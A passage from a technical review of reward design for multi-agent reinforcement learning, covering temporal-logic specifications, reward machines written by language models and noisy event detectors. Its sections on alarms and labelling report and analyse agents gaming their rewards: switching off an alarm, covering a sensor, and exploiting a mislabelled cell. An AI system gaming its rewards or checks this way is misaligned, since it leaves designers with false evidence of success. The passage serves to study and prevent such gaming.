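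Yalcinkaya and colleagues argue that rewarding agents only for their own tasks prevents cooperation. If SpecMAGIC's agents earned rewards only for their own goals on the door maps too, it is unclear why they learned to open doors for one another. They may have learned this because a teammate stuck behind a door can't help them later.

### Whether easy formulas help with hard ones

Training on many specifications could make sparse rewards less of a problem if easy specifications teach skills that hard ones need. Suppose an untrained agent has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching a given goal in the time available. Three such agents with three goals each would complete all nine about once in a billion episodes. Agents that practise one goal at a time would get their first rewards after about ten attempts, and the planner could then combine these skills.

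The number of skills is also small. With four colours and no overlapping regions, there are four possible targets, and each of the other three colours is either forbidden or allowed, which makes 4 × 2³ = 32 goals. SpecMAGIC's agents can practise all 32 in training, but they could never practise all 46,656 team tasks from the start of this section, let alone longer ones.

Including easy formulas in training isn't enough, however. ACC-MARL's training included short tasks and episodes in which some agents had nothing to do, yet the agents still got stuck when only the team's success earned a reward. Starting with easy formulas doesn't always help either. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) moves its agents from one-step tasks to longer ones as their success rate rises, but reports that such a curriculum didn't help LTL2Action in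 a grid of letters.

The evidence therefore favours rewarding the short goals that formulas share over training on more formulas. Rewarding shared goals spreads the training effort across formulas and makes the first reward easier to find, but it works only if agents can learn each goal separately. If a single goal requires ten agents to lift an object together, practising other formulas won't make the first successful lift much more likely unless some of them involve lifting with fewer agents.

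It is still unknown how much the shared practice helps with any particular hard formula. A direct test would train one team on that formula alone and another on many formulas, with the same number of steps and the same shaping, and compare their success on it. Neither the ACC-MARL nor the SpecMAGIC paper reports such a test. SpecMAGIC's training took 15 million steps, or about six hours on one graphics card, which is little compute for thousands of formulas but could be more than a single formula needs.

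The new formulas also use only facts that the agents encountered in training. A policy trained on four colours can follow a new route through them, but SpecRLBench lists adapting to new facts among the problems that researchers have barely explored.

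## Specifications written by language models and events detected wrongly

Even when a reward follows a formula exactly, agents can still exploit a formula that doesn't express what the designer meant, or a labelling function that detects events that never happened. Both risks matter more now that researchers have begun to use language models to write the specifications and vision models to detect the events.

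### An alarm that never sounds

Suppose a team of robots guards a warehouse, and the designer writes

□(alarm → ◇respond),

which means "whenever the alarm sounds, some robot eventually responds". An implication is true whenever its condition is false. If a robot switches the alarm off at the start, "the alarm sounds" is false at every step, so the formula is true even if the warehouse burns down. As with the rug in Osei's experiment, trial and error will probably find this shortcut early.

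The obvious repair is to require that the alarm stay on:

□on ∧ □(alarm → ◇respond).

The robots can now cover the smoke sensor, which leaves the alarm on but silent. They can also put off responding, since "eventually" sets no deadline. A single response at the last step of an episode satisfies the formula for every alarm in that episode.

A stronger repair refers to the fire instead of the alarm and adds a time limit, as in □(fire → ◇[0,20] extinguished). But the program then has to detect fires. If it relies on the smoke sensor, the team can still satisfy the formula by covering the sensor, because the loophole is now in the labelling function. The team also satisfies the new formula whether it prevents fires by keeping the aisles clear or by throwing out all the stock.

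### Random errors and errors that agents can find

Suppose a detector falsely reports "task complete" in 1% of its readings, independently each time. In an episode of 100 readings, the probability of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If four agents each have such a detector, the episode has 400 readings and the probability rises to 98%. A reward machine that accepts any single report will therefore reward the team in nearly every episode, even if the team never completes the task.

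Errors that don't depend on what the agents do mostly obscure the useful signal. If one team actually completes the task in 90% of episodes and another in 40%, the program would reward them in 99.8% and 98.9% of episodes, given 400 readings per episode. The gap between the teams shrinks from 50 percentage points to less than one. Requiring three positive readings in a row from the same detector would solve this problem by reducing the chance of a false completion to about 0.04% per episode.

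Suppose a detector is always wrong about one cell in 100 and always right about the others. Its error rate on randomly chosen cells is 1%, but an agent standing on the bad cell gets a false completion at every step, so requiring three detections in a row doesn't help. Because false completions are rewarded, training leads the agent to that cell, and the detector may end up wrong in most of its readings. In a team with a shared reward, only one agent has to find the cell, and the reward also reinforces whatever its teammates were doing at the time.

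*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) observed this kind of exploitation in a small grid world where a single agent digs for gold and an imperfect model detects whether it has found any. Agents learned to dig in the same square repeatedly. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives a numerical example of a similar case, in which a robot has to fetch coffee from one of two cells in a grid of 108. The sensor is right 99% of the time, but when it detects coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 65%, because the 106 cells without coffee together produce about half as many detections as the two with it. If the robot stays put and the program counts the same reading again as new evidence, its belief that the robot has coffee rises to 88% and then 96%, so a reward based on this belief encourages the robot to stand still.

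One remedy is to account for the dependence between repeated readings of the same square, which made the gold-digging agents much more robust. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) trains a recurrent network to learn such dependencies, but training requires the true labels.

An experiment can reveal exploitation only if the errors are present while the agents are learning. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents with perfect labels and added errors only after training. This design measures how much random errors harm a finished policy, but the agents had no chance to learn to cause errors.

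### Reward machines written by a language model

In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes both the reward machine and the labelling function from a description of the task and a picture of the environment. It writes a Python function to detect each event and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". Another model, or a person in its place, criticizes the draft, and the process repeats for several rounds. The agent then trains on the environment's own sparse reward plus the machine's rewards. Its policy also receives the current instruction as a vector, which lets it reuse skills when a new task has similar instructions.

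All the experiments used single agents, with three training runs each. On three hard puzzles with locked doors and hidden keys, agents with generated machines earned nearly perfect rewards. Agents without them made no progress, even with a bonus for curiosity. In a Minecraft-like world, the agent with a generated machine consistently collected wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while the same algorithm without the machine made little progress. These results show that a language model can break a task into useful stages, but they leave open how its machines compare with an expert's, because the main comparisons were with sparse rewards.

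For three of the seven groups of tasks, a person had to correct the machine.

| Task | Problem with the generated machine | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | No transition for dropping the key | Add one that undoes the progress |
| Find a key in a corridor of rooms | Rewards too rare | Reward entering new rooms |
| Move objects with a robot arm | The arm grasped the object but didn't move it | Rescale the rewards |

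The robot arm's problem was the size of the rewards, not the events, so reading the machine's stages alone wouldn't have revealed it. A language model judged whether the machines and code for another 1,000 tasks were correct. Larger models wrote correct ones more often, but the judge may miss the same errors as the model that made them.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also give two conditions under which, they argue, the machine's rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The first is that no loop through the machine may have a positive total reward. In the corrected door task, for example, picking up the key earns 0.1 and dropping it loses 0.1. The second is that the final reward must exceed the total that an unfinished run can earn. A program can check both conditions, but they aren't sufficient when success is uncertain. Suppose the earlier stages give 0.9 in total and the final one gives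 1. A policy that always completes the earlier stages and finishes in 85% of runs averages 1.75, which is more than the 1.71 averaged by a policy that finishes in 90% of runs and otherwise earns nothing.

### Labels from a camera

ARM-FM's labelling functions are code that reads the simulator's state, which a physical robot can't access. *RM-VLM* uses a vision-language model to detect from images which facts hold. Because such labels are often wrong, the program keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each state of the reward machine. The reward is the change in the total reward the agent is expected to have earned under this belief.

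The update also uses knowledge about which facts can occur together. In a grid world where every object has a colour and a shape, "red" without a shape is probably a mistake. In the paper's example, if the model outputs only "red", the belief that the agent hasn't reached a red object is 94%. If it outputs "red" and "circle" together, the belief that the agent has reached a red object is 84%.

The researchers had a language model write the facts and then a machine for each of 12 tasks, ten times per task. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to an expert's; the other six produced malformed machines. The researchers trained the agents with the experts' machines instead, so the agents' success rates reflect errors in the labels but not in the generated machines.

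Label quality varied widely. In a robot-arm environment, the vision model correctly judged whether a window was fully open in 59% of frames, while always answering "no" would have been correct in 64%. On a task that required closing a drawer and the window and locking both, agents succeeded 53% of the time with the belief, 16% when the program treated every label as correct, and 97% with true labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same vision-based reward, so bad labels don't fully determine the outcome.

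The researchers also randomly flipped correct labels in a grid task where the agent had to visit six objects in a certain colour order. Even rare errors often put the program in the wrong machine state.

| Labels flipped | Episodes with a wrong machine state | Success, trusting every label | Success, with the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

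The second column applies to the version that trusts every label. The belief clearly helps, but it requires an estimate of how often the detector errs. When the true flip rate was 5%, assuming a rate of 10% reduced success from 52% to zero.

These are all single-agent tests, and they provide little evidence about errors that agents learn to cause. The flipped labels were random, and the robot-arm agents learned from a fixed set of recorded runs, so they couldn't explore to find situations that fooled the vision model. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), an agent could learn to exploit such errors. The program learns a labelling function from labelled examples, and a single agent then explores and trains on the rewards that this function produces. Li, Klassen and colleagues judged the resulting behaviour by the true labels, which is necessary to expose any gaming.

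### Learning the machine from unreliable sensors

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* introduces Prob-IRM, a method that learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels. For each recorded run, Prob-IRM uses the probability of each event at each step to draw ten possible versions of what happened. It then searches for a short machine that agrees with most of these versions. If the machine's predictions about how episodes end are wrong too often, Prob-IRM learns a new one. The method assumes that whether an episode has succeeded is known with certainty.

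In single-agent office tasks where one or two sensors were right 80% or 90% of the time, Prob-IRM nearly always did as well as a correct hand-written machine. With 80% accuracy, agents reliably visited up to three places in order, but performance fell at four and collapsed at five, because the chance of a run without sensor errors falls exponentially as the task gets longer.

When all three sensors in the coffee task were unreliable, the learned machine did better than the correct machine, which describes the task exactly. At every step, the program assigns a small probability to the robot having both collected coffee and reached the office. With the correct machine, this probability accumulates until the program ends the episode early. The learned machine slows the accumulation.

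### Language models and robot teams

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LAMARL*, tested language-model reward design on teams of robots. The robots must spread out evenly within a shape, such as a letter, without colliding. A language model answers a series of questions about the task and then writes two Python functions. The first gives a reward of 1 if a robot is inside the shape, isn't colliding and has explored the free space nearby, and 0 otherwise. The second is a simple movement rule that training encourages the robots to imitate. The reward is a precise program, but the researchers didn't derive it from a temporal logic formula or a reward machine.

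A team of 30 simulated robots trained on the generated reward covered 58.4% of the shape on average, compared with 58.2% for a carefully designed controller and 56.3% for robots trained on a hand-written reward. Eight physical robots also formed the shapes without collisions. The robots with the hand-written reward had no movement rule to imitate, so the comparison doesn't show that the generated reward was better. The rule seems to have mattered a great deal, because without it the robots still collided on the letters L and T after 4,000 training episodes.

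Zhu and colleagues also found that, across 200 attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote functions with the same logic as their reference versions 68.5% of the time with the full prompt, 40% without the guiding questions and 2.5% without ready-made helper functions. Almost a third of the attempts failed even with a prompt written for this one task, though current models would probably do better. A designer with a new task would have no reference version to compare the functions with. The system includes a review by the language model, but the paper doesn't report how often the review catches a mistake.

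LAMARL doesn't test detection errors, because its reward uses exact positions from the simulator. In HyPOLE's noisy StarCraft battles, the program also computed the reward from the true state. The results on wrong labels come from single agents, so they may not hold for multiple agents.

The formula determines how detection errors combine across a team. If any one of four agents can complete the task, each detector can cause a false completion, as in the 98% example. If all four must be in place at once, independent false reports almost never coincide, but four detectors that each recognize a real arrival 99% of the time will recognize all four together only 96% of the time. Agents that use copies of the same vision model may not make independent errors. If one copy falsely reports an arrival at some spot, the others can too, so a team could learn to gather there.

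### Checking a specification before training

A designer can find some of these mistakes without training any agents. The simplest check is to have a program produce the shortest run that satisfies the formula. For the alarm formula, this is a run in which nothing happens, so the formula doesn't require anyone to guard the warehouse.

Model checking is more thorough because a program examines every possible run of a simplified model of the environment and either proves that a property always holds or returns a counterexample. The designer could check whether every fire is put out within 20 steps in every run that satisfies the repaired alarm formula. A counterexample might be a run in which a robot covers the sensor at step 1 and a fire starts at step 2. But if the model omits that robots can cover the sensor, the formula may pass the check and still fail in the warehouse.

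Comparing machines is another option. *RM-VLM* compared each generated machine with the expert's by listing the shortest sequences of events that each accepted, up to 15 events long. Without an expert's version, a designer could have a language model write several machines and inspect the runs on which their results differ. A machine that includes dropping the key and one that doesn't would differ on the run "pick up the key, then drop it", and the designer could decide which is right. This wouldn't find a mistake that all the machines share.

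Reward machines learned from experience need a further check, because they can fit every recorded run and still be wrong. Suppose the task is to get coffee and reach the office, and the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine. Every successful run includes coffee, but *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* points out that Prob-IRM would learn the shorter task "reach the office". A robot trained with that reward machine might skip the coffee in a building with a different layout. An earlier method looks for sequences up to a chosen length that the reward machine accepts but the environment can't produce, and uses them as negative examples until it finds no more. Prob-IRM doesn't yet do this, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues leave the formal verification of generated reward machines to future work.

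These checks all assume that the labels are correct. Testing the labelling function requires comparing its output with what really happened. Runs of the trained agents are the most informative for this, since training may have led the agents to situations that the function mislabels. If a person reviews 60 randomly chosen completions that the function detected and finds them all genuine, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of detected completions are false. The designer needs a new sample after any further training, because the agents may have found another mistake in the function.
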